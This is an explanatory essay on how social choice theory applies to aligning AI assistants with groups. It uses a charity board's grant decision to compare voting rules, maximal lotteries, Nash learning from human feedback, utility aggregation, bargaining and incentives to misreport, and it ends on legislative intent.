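Copeland's rule always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, but a Borda count may not. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which three people rank blue first, then red, then green, and two rank red first, then green, then blue. Blue is the majority's favourite, but red wins the Borda count by 7 to 6. They treat this as a plain failure, which is debatable because two of the five people put blue last and nobody puts red last. Copeland's rule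 has the opposite weakness of ignoring the size of a majority, so a unanimous preference for repairs over the office counts no more than a two-to-one vote.

Neither rule accounts for how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from richer families. Most of them would rather not read about a federal grant for low-income students, so training removes the information from the answers, which greatly harms the few who need it. They suggest learning a range of possible scores for each reply instead of one number. When they trained a model on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, this method detected the conflict by itself. A board's assistant could ask for a vote when the range is wide.

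Real reward models have a further problem because they compute every score from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank one reply above a second even when every annotator prefers the second. So a trained model could in principle rank the office above repairs, which no ordinary count of the board's rankings would do.

### Who decides what the members compare

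The office refit, which nobody prefers to repairs, breaks the three-way tie in the board's Borda count. It also affects the scores under Copeland's rule, since the other three plans would have one win each without it.

Voting theorists call options clones if nobody ranks another option between them. By this definition, repairs and the office are clones, because all three members put the office directly below repairs. More often, clones are different wordings of one idea, like the second draft that let lower rents win a Borda count. Developers can merge exact copies, but *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) points out that exact copies are unlikely, since even near-copies may differ by a synonym.

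The remedy is to weight each reply by how much of the space of possible replies lies closest to it. Two near-copies then share roughly the weight one would have had alone. The developer still has to decide how to measure closeness. A measure based on meaning would put repairs and the office far apart, so the office would still determine the board's result.

The result also depends on how often each plan appears in the comparisons. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) explain in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model scores each reply against the other replies in the training data. Suppose the office is off the list and new flats appear in the comparisons twice as often as each of the other plans. Repairs then have the highest average, because they beat new flats. Lower rents win if repairs appear most often, and new flats win if lower rents appear most often. A developer who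 chose the comparisons would therefore have, perhaps without ever knowing it, much the same power as the chair who chose the order of votes.

### The maximal lottery

A rule can return a probability for each option instead of a single winner. Peter Fishburn developed one such rule systematically in 1984. It starts with a margin matrix, in which each entry is the number of members who prefer the row's option to the column's, minus the number who prefer the reverse.

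| | Repairs | New flats | Lower rents | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 0 | +1 | −1 | +3 |
| New flats | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Lower rents | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Office | −3 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Call the matrix M, and let pᵢ be the lottery's probability of choosing plan i. The lottery is maximal if, for every plan j,

p₁M₁ⱼ + p₂M₂ⱼ + p₃M₃ⱼ + p₄M₄ⱼ ≥ 0

This means no plan beats the lottery by average majority margin. No other lottery beats it either, because another lottery's margin is an average of the margins for single plans.

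A lottery could give repairs, new flats and lower rents a one-third chance each, and the office none. Its average margin is (0 − 1 + 1)/3 = 0 against repairs, (1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0 against new flats, (−1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0 against lower rents and (3 − 1 + 1)/3 = 1 against the office. None of these is negative, so the lottery is maximal. It is also the only maximal lottery. Brandl and Brandt (2021) note in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* that there is always exactly one when the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent.

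*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proves that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets two conditions. First, adding variants of one option must not change the probabilities of the others. Second, if two groups would separately choose the same lottery, they must also choose it when they vote together. No rule that avoids chance can meet both conditions.

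The protection covers exact clones but not near-copies. Suppose 501 voters prefer repairs to new flats and 499 prefer new flats. Repairs get all the probability. If somebody redrafts the new-flats proposal so that two voters switch to it from repairs, and everyone prefers the new draft to the old one, the new draft gets all the probability. A majority rule arguably should respond like this, but this gives a lot of power to whoever has time to keep redrafting.

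Most cycles have less even margins than the charity's. When three options form a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin in the vote between the other two. In the Swedish hospital case of 1931, not building beat the cheaper plan by 5 votes, the full plan beat not building by 38, and the cheaper plan would probably have beaten the full plan by 10. The cheaper plan therefore gets a 72% chance, not building 19%, and the full plan, which the chamber adopted, 9%.

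But if ten of the 16 members who preferred not building to the full plan had instead preferred the full plan, its chance would have fallen to 7%. Extra support for the full plan helps the cheaper plan, because the cheaper plan beats it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists maximal lotteries as failing monotonicity, the condition that moving an option up the rankings should never reduce its chance. A politician might find this failure harder to defend than the use of chance.

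### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, applied the same idea to training a language model. In place of a reward model they train a preference model, which reads two replies together and estimates P(y ≻ z), the share of people who would choose y over z. Because it doesn't have to give each reply a single score, it can represent a cycle. They then look for the policy π, meaning the chat model's probabilities of giving each reply, that solves

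max over π of the min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

The policy should do as well as possible against its most successful opponent, where the two compete to produce the reply that people prefer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy. In practice, the model trains against a blend of its current version and an earlier one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that this kind of training approximates a maximal lottery.

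If one reply beats every other (a Condorcet winner), the trained model always gives that reply. If there is no such reply and there are no ties, the model mixes at least three replies, according to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that when there is a Condorcet winner, the preference model only needs to get the winner of each pair right. In a cycle, the percentages also matter because they determine the mix.

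*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects that preparing for the worst opponent may be too pessimistic a goal for a chat model. That seems fair for a model that helps people with their emails, but the goal suits a board better, because Omar and Lena will look for the plan that beats the one the assistant picked.

### How much average benefit a rule can lose

Comparisons show which reply people like better, but not by how much. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how much average benefit a training method can lose as a result. They measure the loss by distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the average benefit from the best possible policy to the average benefit from the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means people may get, on average, only half the benefit they could have had.

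Their results assume that each person's benefit from a reply lies between 0 and 1, and that everyone follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own with a shared constant β. Someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 chooses the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 99% of the time when β is 5. With enough comparisons, the distortion of Nash learning is at most

(β/2) × (exp(β) + 1) / (exp(β) − 1)

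The limit on Nash learning's distortion is about 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.5 when β is 5. No method can guarantee lower distortion if each person supplies only one comparison. For large β, the distortion of standard reward-model training is at least about twice as high. It can grow exponentially with β when the model has to stay close to its starting point, but the limit for Nash learning still holds.

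*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a short proof. If a person values the lottery's choice at u and a rival at v, the chance that they pick the lottery's choice minus the chance that they pick the rival is at most (β/2)u − cv, where c = (exp(β) − 1)/(exp(β) + 1). The proof averages this difference over everyone, with the best possible policy as the rival. The average can't be negative, because no policy beats a maximal lottery. So β/2 times the lottery's average benefit is at least c times the best possible average benefit, and rearranging gives the formula.

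The limit rises with β because people who always choose the better reply never reveal how much better it is. Fixed rankings like the board's are the extreme case, in which the formula guarantees nothing. The lottery still delivers at least a third of the best possible average. Every member ranks the office below repairs, so the best plan on average must be one of the other three, and the lottery picks it a third of the time. Always choosing repairs has no such guarantee, because Lena might care enormously about lower rents while nobody else cares much about anything.

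A method that does well on average can still serve one group badly. Brodkey and colleagues designed a method that gives different groups different lotteries and meets the same limit for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The charity's assistant could use something like this to answer tenants' questions, but not for the grant, because Ruth can't have repairs while Omar has new flats.

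### Shares for minorities

Maximal lotteries give minorities a chance only when majorities cycle. If new flats and repairs are the only options and 51% of people prefer new flats, the lottery always picks new flats. Kim and colleagues criticise both Nash learning and standard training for this, and want each option's chance of being chosen to reflect how many people rank it first.

Random dictatorship does so exactly. The assistant picks a member at random and follows that member's first choice. For the charity, this gives each of the three plans a one-third chance, the same result as the maximal lottery. But if Lena adopted Ruth's ranking, the maximal lottery would choose repairs every time, while random dictatorship would still give Omar's first choice, new flats, a one-in-three chance. Random dictatorship also gives nobody a reason to submit a false ranking, which is why *Algorithmic Impact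 Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as its main example of such a rule.

The drawback of random dictatorship is that it ignores compromises. If all three members ranked the run-down house next door second, the maximal lottery would always choose it, but random dictatorship never would.

Random dictatorship is also hard to build into training, because populations with different first choices can produce identical comparisons. Kim and colleagues work out which shares of first choices are consistent with the comparisons and choose a policy close to those shares. A setting lets the developer move gradually from proportional shares towards the Condorcet winner. Nash learning can't easily replace this method. Shi and colleagues proved that no smooth way of turning comparisons into payoffs guarantees a single equilibrium that matches a chosen spread of replies.

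Another possibility is to offer people several answers. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) shows that drawing more answers from a Nash-trained model isn't enough to meet the paper's goal for this approach, because the model repeats the same answer when one answer beats all others. A parliament might instead want a few rankings that represent the views of hundreds of members. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) proves that one kind of proportional selection is always possible when preferences are single-peaked, but majorities don't cycle in those cases anyway.

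### Would a board or a legislature accept a lottery?

Brandl and colleagues expect that choosing a US president by lottery would be highly controversial, but that a small group voting repeatedly on where to meet might welcome a lottery. Following Condorcet, they treat a cycle as a kind of tie, and legislatures have used chance to settle ties. Sweden's 1973 election left parliament with 175 members on each side, and until the next election it settled tied votes by drawing lots.

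The charity's members might still vote a lottery down. With the office left out, suppose Lena likes lower rents best and new flats least, and values repairs at more than halfway between them. She then prefers repairs for certain to a one-third chance of each plan. So does Ruth, and together they outvote Omar. If all three members feel this way about their middle plans, each plan beats the lottery by two votes to one. If they all value their middle plans at less than halfway, the lottery beats each plan by two to one. A maximal lottery is unbeatable only in the sense that no rival has a winning margin, on average, against the plans it draws, which doesn't mean members would vote to hold the lottery.

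Chance is easier to accept when choices are small and frequent. Suppose the charity has a weekly fund that can pay for a minor repair, a deposit for somebody on the waiting list, or help for a tenant behind on rent, and that the members' rankings form the same cycle. Over a year of weekly draws, each purpose would get about 17 weeks, usually within three or four. If the payments are all about the same size, taking turns would be simpler and give more even shares. Splitting the fund into thirds would also give more even shares without a draw.

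A lottery is more useful when members or their preferences change. Brandl and Brandt describe a way to run one without asking anyone for a full ranking, using an urn of balls labelled with the options. In each round, a random member draws two balls and chooses between their labels. The chosen label is the group's decision for that round, and the member relabels the losing ball to match before returning both to the urn. Occasionally, somebody gives a random ball a random label so that no option disappears for good. With many balls, few random labels and enough rounds, the share of rounds each option wins comes close to its probability in the maximal lottery.

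It can take a long time, though. If an urn started with equal numbers of balls for the charity's four original plans, the office would have almost a one-in-five chance of winning the first round.

The grant is a single choice that the board can't easily undo, so no later draws will balance out a bad one. Whichever option is drawn, two members will prefer another, and if they can call for a new draw, the process might never end. The lottery can settle the choice only if the board commits beforehand to accept the result of a single draw.

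A resolution could list the three plans and their chances, have the members roll a die at the meeting, and require all three votes to reopen the result. The members would never vote unanimously to replace one of the three plans with another. The assistant should calculate the chances but not make the draw. If Ruth could privately ask a Nash-trained model three times and report her favorite answer, she would have a 70% chance of getting repairs.

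The resolution also has to cover what happens if the winning plan can't go ahead. If the roofers double their price and the board drops repairs, new flats beat lower rents in the next vote. Omar would gain if the assistant reported that repairs had become too expensive, so the board should set a price limit before the draw.

A legislature would find it harder to commit to a lottery's result. Its members have to give voters reasons for their decisions, and a new majority can usually repeal a law chosen by lottery as easily as any other. A lottery seems better suited to a decision the state can carry out quickly, such as choosing one of three sites for a clinic, than to a tax rate that every later budget can change.

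### Training in advance and deciding now

Even a perfectly trained model would compute the wrong group's choice, because reward models and Nash learning combine the preferences of annotators, whom a developer recruited months earlier to compare replies to other people's questions. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the people with a stake in an AI system are typically not its annotators. If the charity's assistant leans towards lower rents because of its training, that lean is not evidence of what Ruth, Omar and Lena prefer.

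A board doesn't need the approximation, because it has only a few members and a short list of options. The assistant can ask every member for a ranking and count the rankings with a short program. Any member can repeat the count by hand. The program should report any cycle before it reports a winner, so that nobody mistakes the output of a tie-breaking rule for the will of the board.

The members should choose the rule before they see one another's rankings. Once they had seen them, Ruth would argue for the Borda count, which picks repairs. Lena would argue for Copeland's rule with a coin toss to break the tie, since it can only pick lower rents or repairs, her two favourites. Omar would argue for the maximal lottery, the only one of the three that could pick new flats.

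## Adding up utilities, bargaining, and the incentive to misreport

Rankings leave out how much members care. Omar ranks lower rents above repairs, but he might think lower rents are nearly as good as new flats and repairs are a waste of money, or he might see little difference among the three. If the assistant scores each plan for each member and adds up the scores, the result can't be a cycle, because totals can always be ranked from highest to lowest, apart from ties.

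Economists call such numbers utilities and often measure them with gambles. If we leave out the office, Lena's favourite plan is lower rents, which we can score as 10, and her last choice is new flats, which we can score as 0. If she would be equally happy with repairs for certain or with an 80% chance of lower rents and a 20% chance of new flats, repairs score 8.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the choice of weights

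The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group has little freedom in how it combines utilities if it accepts two conditions. Its choices under uncertainty must be as consistent as each member's, and it must be indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. Apart from a constant that affects no decision, the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

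w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) covers the case of an AI agent with several principals. A policy, meaning a full plan for what the agent will do in every situation, is Pareto-optimal if no principal could do better without another doing worse. If the principals have the same beliefs about the world, the agent achieves this by maximising a weighted sum of their utilities, for some fixed set of weights.

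The theorem doesn't determine the weights. An assistant that cared only about Ruth would be Pareto-optimal too, and Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, uses a case like this to show that the condition is not enough for an agreement. Equal weights sound like the obvious answer, but they mean nothing until somebody decides how to compare one member's utilities with another's. Suppose the members' answers about gambles give these numbers:

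| | Repairs | New flats | Lower rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Omar | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Lena | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 11 | 19 |

Lower rents win. Suppose instead that the assistant gives each member 100 points and divides them among the plans in the same proportions. Almost all of Ruth's points go to repairs, while Omar and Lena each split theirs between two plans. Repairs then win with about 135 points, against 103 for lower rents and 62 for new flats.

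Both scales treat the members equally and fit everything they said about gambles. Multiplying all of Ruth's numbers by nine wouldn't change any choice she makes, so no question about her own choices can show which scale is right. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which models a robot that serves several people, assumes that everyone's utilities add up to the same total. That is a reasonable convention, but on this board it would decide where the grant goes. If the assistant knows only how each member ranks the four plans and scores them 3, 2, 1 and 0, weighting the members equally gives a Borda count.

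### When members disagree about the facts

Members may also have different beliefs. Ruth might expect the roofs to leak this winter while Lena expects them to hold. Critch and Russell show that fixed weights can then miss agreements every member would welcome.

In one example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. A robot that always weights them equally splits the cake in half, so each gets a value of 20. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

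The general rule is that at every step, a Pareto-optimal agent chooses the action with the highest value of

w₁P₁E₁ + w₂P₂E₂

Here w₁ is Alice's starting weight, P₁ is the probability she originally assigned to what the agent has seen so far, and E₁ is the utility she would expect from the action given those observations. The second term contains the same quantities for Bob. Weight therefore shifts towards whoever predicted better. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, seeing a red cake raises Alice's share of the weight to 90%.

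Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena start with equal weights and put the chance of a serious leak in any winter at 80%, 50% and 20%. After one winter with a leak, their weights are 53%, 33% and 13%. After two, they are 69%, 27% and 4%. The assistant would then give almost no weight to what Lena wants for the tenants, because she was wrong about the roofs.

Lena might have agreed to this at the start, since she expected her own weight to grow, but it still seems a poor rule for a board. Alice and Bob can't both be right about the cake. Their bet produces 30 units of utility in total whatever the cake's colour, while splitting the cake produces 40. They both expect to gain from betting only because their forecasts conflict. A legislator's weight also belongs to the voters, who may not want their representative to bet it on a forecast.

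The arrangement also might not last, because after the second leak Omar and Lena would both gain from a vote to restore equal weights. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such a contract works only if the principals still uphold it after the bets are settled. Their result also assumes that the principals know one another's beliefs and still disagree. If Ruth has had the roofs surveyed, Lena should ask to see the survey before betting against it. A board could instead use members' track records to decide whose forecasts the assistant trusts, while giving everyone's wishes the same weight.

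### Nash bargaining

Members also have to prefer the agreement to having none. Critch points out that a Pareto-optimal policy may not meet this condition, because it can give a member less than they would get without an agreement.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in 1950 that starts from what each party gets without an agreement. Call these utilities d₁, d₂ and d₃. Among the options that leave nobody worse off than that, the assistant chooses the one with the highest product of gains:

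(U₁ − d₁)(U₂ − d₂)(U₃ − d₃)

Doubling all of Lena's utilities doubles every product, so the winner stays the same and nobody has to compare her scale with Omar's. Nash proved that when two parties can also agree on lotteries, this is the only rule with that property and three others: no available agreement is better for both parties than the winner, parties in identical positions get the same, and removing a losing option doesn't change the winner.

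Suppose each member's utilities for the four plans are 3, 2, 1 and 0 in order of preference. If the office refit is the default, Ruth starts with 2, Omar with 0 and Lena with 1. Repairs would give each of them one more point, and both other plans would leave Ruth worse off, so the board chooses repairs. Any other default stays, because it is some member's favourite. Nash bargaining therefore gives the same results here as requiring unanimity, even if the members can also agree on lotteries.

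Bargaining is more useful when the default is bad for everyone. Suppose the charity loses the grant if the members can't agree, and each member rates that outcome one point below their last choice. If the assistant has to pick a single plan, it multiplies the members' gains over losing the grant. The products are 24 for repairs, 12 for lower rents, 8 for new flats and 6 for the office, so it picks repairs.

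But Lena could pretend that losing the grant would hardly bother her and rate it 1.5, between her second and third choices. The other two plans then drop out because she claims to prefer losing the grant to either of them. Repairs now score 4 × 2 × 0.5 = 4, and lower rents, her first choice, win with 1 × 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. Critch warns about this incentive to misreport and leaves the problem for later work.

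### One shared assistant or one for each member

The bargaining could happen inside one shared assistant, or each member could have an assistant that negotiates with the others. Critch and Russell hope that people will share systems, such as office software that a team controls jointly. Critch worries that parties who can't agree on how a shared system should behave will get separate ones that compete. That might lead to disputes between household robots in a family, or an arms race between states.

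Personal assistants have advantages for a board. Omar's assistant could help him plan a motion against Lena's favourite without also knowing her secrets. The assistants could search far more possible deals than the members have time for, perhaps including trades lasting several years. But a member with a better assistant might get better deals, and the charity would still need a single agent to place the order with the roofers.

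Negotiation also doesn't remove the board's cycle, because the third assistant can always break up a deal between the other two by making one of them a better offer. Software might go round the cycle hundreds of times in a morning. If deals bind as soon as two assistants sign, the fastest pair wins, and if they bind at a deadline, the last offer may win. The board would therefore need rules for the negotiation, as it does for its meetings.

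The members might not even be able to settle on how to set up their assistants. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (Roberson, 2026) studies principals who compete while each designs incentives for their own agents. Myerson showed in 1982 that such a game may have no exact equilibrium, because a tiny change in one principal's arrangement can stop another principal's arrangement from keeping their agent honest. Roberson proves that, under broad conditions, an equilibrium exists if the principals tolerate a small incentive for their agents to deviate. This applies to AI assistants only if they know things their members don't and have some reason to conceal them.

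Albania's government has announced a version of one assistant per member. Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed Diella, a chatbot that began on a government website, as a minister in September 2025. A month later he said that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 assistants. Each lawmaker in the ruling party would get one, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania’s AI minister ‘pregnant’ with 83 children, PM says* (2025). Parliament has 140 seats, according to Associated Press' *Albania’s AI ‘minister’ makes its debut with an address to parliament* (2025), so 57 members would have none. The government aims to have the assistants in operation by the end of 2026, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*.

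The announced tasks are taking notes, briefing members on what they missed, drawing on knowledge of EU law and suggesting replies. Rama joked that an assistant would tell a member back from a coffee break "who you should counter-attack". None of this involves negotiating with another member's assistant, so the 83 assistants, all serving one side, would be closer to secretaries.

The 83 assistants may not be very independent of one another, either. A state agency developed Diella with Microsoft, and Rama said the assistants would have Diella's knowledge. If they all run on one system, whoever maintains it could bias the advice to the whole majority at once. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency is now under investigation over alleged bid-rigging.

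In October 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court rejected an opposition challenge to Diella's appointment but stressed that using AI cannot transfer or replace public powers or accountability (Albanian Daily News, *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment*, 2026). On that reasoning, an assistant could propose a deal, but the member would still have to vote for it.

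### Why honesty may not pay

Adding up utilities and bargaining both rely on what members report, which may give members an incentive to misreport. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite each proved in the 1970s that this problem is nearly unavoidable. Their result applies to any rule that picks one winner from the members' rankings without using chance, where members may have any ranking and at least three options can win. Under such a rule, either one member always decides the result, or a member can sometimes gain by misreporting.

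Omar can do this under the Borda count, which honestly gives repairs, his third choice. Suppose he reports lower rents first, then new flats, the office and repairs:

| | Ruth | Lena | Omar (honest) | Total | Omar (false) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 3 | 2 | 1 | **6** | 0 | 5 |
| Lower rents | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | **6** |
| New flats | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Office | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

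Lower rents now win, and Omar does prefer them to repairs. He had to stop ranking his favourite, new flats, first, because only moving repairs to the bottom would have produced a tie. Ruth can't undo the result by changing her ranking, because lower rents have six points from Omar and Lena alone and every other plan has two from them. The false ranking can also do harm later, because an assistant that relies on it for small decisions will infer that Omar would rather refit the office than mend a roof.

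Asking for utilities gives members more room to exaggerate. In the earlier table, where lower rents won by 19 to 18, Ruth valued new flats at 1. If she reports 10, new flats win with 20, even though she barely prefers them to lower rents.

Payments can remove this incentive if members value everything in money. Fickinger and colleagues mention schemes that make each person pay for the loss their influence causes others. Suppose each point in that table is worth £1,000. Ruth's false report would reduce the other two members' total from 19 points to 10, so she would owe £9,000 for a result worth £1,000 to her. But a charity can hardly charge board members for getting their way, and in a legislature such payments would favour the richest members.

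Watching what members do instead of asking them doesn't avoid the problem, because Gibbard's result covers any process in which people's actions determine the outcome. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a later paper also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, apply his 1978 extension to robots that learn from behaviour. Even with chance allowed, the only processes that never reward strategic behaviour are random mixtures of two kinds. One kind allows only two possible outcomes, and the other lets one person choose from a set of lotteries. Random dictatorship is one such mixture.

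The same paper shows that a common learning method is easy to manipulate. The method selects preferences that would make the robot's behaviour match the average of people's demonstrations. Suppose the charity's assistant similarly averaged the repairs budgets that members asked for. Ruth wants £50,000, Omar £10,000 and Lena £90,000. If Ruth and Omar ask for what they want, Lena can get her £90,000 by asking for £210,000.

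### Learning from acts that have a cost

In an assistance game, a robot acts for a person without knowing at first what that person wants. A single person has an incentive to teach the robot well, but when there are several, each may want to mislead it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that the robot learn from actions that affect the people who take them. The humans act first, and the robot then infers their payoffs and tries to maximise the sum.

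A person's total payoff is β times the payoff from their own act, plus the payoff from what the robot does afterwards. Suppose payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to M. Choosing anything but their favourite act lowers the first term by at least β, and misleading the robot can raise the second by at most M. So if β is greater than M, a person does best by acting on their true preferences, whatever the others do and however the robot uses what it sees.

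On the board's scale of 3, 2, 1 and 0, β has to be more than 3. Each member would first spend a small fund on one of the four plans, and the assistant would then spend the grant according to what it had inferred. The guarantee holds only if members care more than three times as much about what their small funds achieve as about the whole grant, which is hardly plausible. It would help if members made many small choices of their own before each choice by the assistant, because their losses from pretending would add up.

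Smaller stakes still reduce the temptation to misreport. Fickinger and colleagues analyse three people who each vote for one of three options, with a random draw to break ties, which is the board's position without the office. If everyone votes honestly there is a three-way tie, and Ruth could make new flats win by voting for them. When votes are only announcements, a voter can sometimes gain by lying for a third of all possible sets of utilities. When the voter's own act matters as much as the robot's, this is true for only a ninth.

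Honest choices also give the robot too little information. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, but neither person would ever choose it. Fickinger and colleagues address this by having the robot carry out a person's choice only the first time that person makes it. People then choose options in order of preference, because they want the better ones sooner, and the robot learns their full rankings. It still doesn't learn how strongly they feel, so it can miss the best option. With M options, the worst-case loss grows roughly as √(M log M).

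A legislature fits these conditions badly. In the model, a person's payoff from acting comes from the same preferences the robot is trying to learn. A politician's vote or speech also brings rewards from voters, party leaders and possible allies. If those rewards matter most, a large β makes members behave predictably, but the assistant learns what pleases their supporters instead of which policy the members want. And when everyone knows a motion will fail, voting for it has almost no effect on policy, so members can use their votes to send whatever signal they like.

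Fickinger and colleagues discuss Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users trained to make racist remarks within a day of its release in 2016. They argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, because those users would have had something to lose. Public exposure probably discourages abuse, but it doesn't make politicians candid. In 1934, most Swedish Social Democrats voted on the record for the smallest telephone budget in order to get the largest. An assistant learning from that roll call would have concluded that they wanted to spend less.

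Private choices that involve a real sacrifice are better evidence of what people want. If Lena spends her Saturdays helping tenants with their rent, she probably cares about rents. But Omar may care just as much about the waiting list and be unable to volunteer because he works weekends. An assistant to a parliament would do better to treat a vote as a decision to carry out rather than as evidence of what its members want.

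## Filling gaps in an instruction and following it after the majority changes

Suppose the board passes this resolution with Ruth's and Lena's votes: "Spend this year's grant on repairing the flats we own." A month later, a surveyor reports that one small block has crumbling walls under its leaking roof. Repairing it would cost £50,000, while demolishing and rebuilding it would cost £40,000. The resolution is valid, but nobody at the meeting considered this case, and the assistant can't tell whether rebuilding counts as repairing.

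It could ask what the board was trying to achieve. Ruth wanted sound buildings, so she would probably accept a new block. Lena voted for repairs largely to keep the charity away from building sites, so she wouldn't. Omar voted against the resolution but would welcome almost any new building.

### Whether a majority can have a purpose

Courts have the same trouble with statutes, and often try to settle unclear wording by looking for the legislature's intent. Shepsle's 1992 article, which introduced the slogan that Congress is a "they", argued that "legislative intent" is an oxymoron. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, separates the argument into two parts. First, if majorities cycle, the text that passes may reflect the order of the votes more than what a majority wanted. Second, even without a cycle, members can support the same text for opposite reasons. One might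 vote for a policy because it will work, and another because it won't work but will look like action. We can infer from the vote only that a majority preferred the bill to the existing law.

In *Lost in Translation*, Lupia and McCubbins (2005) object to this use of cycles. Arrow's theorem doesn't show how often legislators' rankings produce a cycle, and the results about chaotic majorities assume that members foresee all the consequences of their votes and can change the law effortlessly and as often as they like. Doerfler mentions another reply, from the linguist Timothy Grinsell. A single person who weighs several criteria can cycle too, for example when judging who is "healthy" or "nice", and we still credit that person with intentions.

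These replies work fairly well for legislatures in general, but they don't help with the block, because Ruth and Lena's disagreement about reasons doesn't depend on a cycle. If Omar resigned, they would still disagree about whether to rebuild it.

### Accepting the reasons and rejecting the conclusion

The assistant could try breaking the question into smaller ones. Suppose all three members agree that it should rebuild the block only if rebuilding counts as repair (P) and the grant will cover the full cost (Q).

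| | P: rebuilding counts as repair | Q: the grant will cover it | P and Q: rebuild the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Lena | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

A group's majority can accept P, accept Q and reject "P and Q", even when each member's answers are consistent. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this pattern in courts with several judges, where a majority can accept every point the plaintiff needs and still rule against the plaintiff. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved more generally that no procedure can always produce complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts any combination of consistent individual judgments, treats all members alike and handles every proposition in the same way.

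The block comes down if the board votes only on the reasons and lets the conclusion follow, but stays if the board votes only on the conclusion. Voting on reasons at least gives the assistant an explanation that fits the decision, but it also gives members a reason to misreport their views. If Omar wants to stop a project he thinks the charity can't afford, he can make P fail by pretending to reject it as well.

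An assistant that relies on old minutes could run into this problem even if nobody voted on the conclusion. Suppose the board resolved in March that rebuilding counts as repair, and in April that the grant would cover it. An assistant that combined the two in May would demolish the block against the judgment of two of the three members. If members answered each question by tossing a coin, the pattern in the table would occur about 9% of the time on a board of three, and almost 25% of the time in a very large parliament. Real judgments aren't coin tosses, so these figures only roughly indicate the risk. But an assistant that draws conclusions from dozens of old decisions has many chances to reach one that the board would reject.

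### Reading a text with many authors

Doerfler agrees that Congress has almost no intentions beyond enacting the text, but thinks Shepsle gave the wrong reason. Members' views don't have to match for a group to share an intention, and matching views aren't enough. Two strangers who happen to walk side by side through a park both intend to walk there, but they aren't taking a walk together. If two friends agree to take a trip and one lets the other choose the destination, both are committed to a place that one of them may never have considered. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its staff have never heard of, because they accept that its chief lawyer decides whether to settle.

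Congress has no arrangement like this. Members let committees and staff write bills, but they don't treat the committee's understanding of a bill as binding and often contradict it in speeches. If the chamber amends the bill, nobody has the job of reconciling what the committee meant with what the amendment's sponsors meant. Doerfler allows some exceptions where Congress has formally committed itself. For example, one act defines common words such as "person" for all federal statutes, and some statutes open with a statement of purpose.

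A board can create the missing arrangement in one sentence, such as "Ruth decides what counts as a repair." That would settle the question about the block even if the board's majorities cycle. A company's lawyer usually has authority because the board delegated it, directly or indirectly. A divided board that has delegated nothing is therefore in much the same position as Congress.

The legal philosopher Richard Ekins defends the idea of legislative intent in *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012). On his account, legislators share a standing intention to act through their procedures, and when they pass a bill they adopt the plan it contains, which all of them could examine. The legislature's intention is that plan, including how its means are supposed to serve its ends. Lena's dislike of building sites would count only if it was part of the plan before the board. His account works well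 for a carefully drafted bill with a clear aim. It is less helpful when members kept the wording vague because they couldn't agree. It also offers little help with the charity's one-sentence resolution, which contains hardly any plan.

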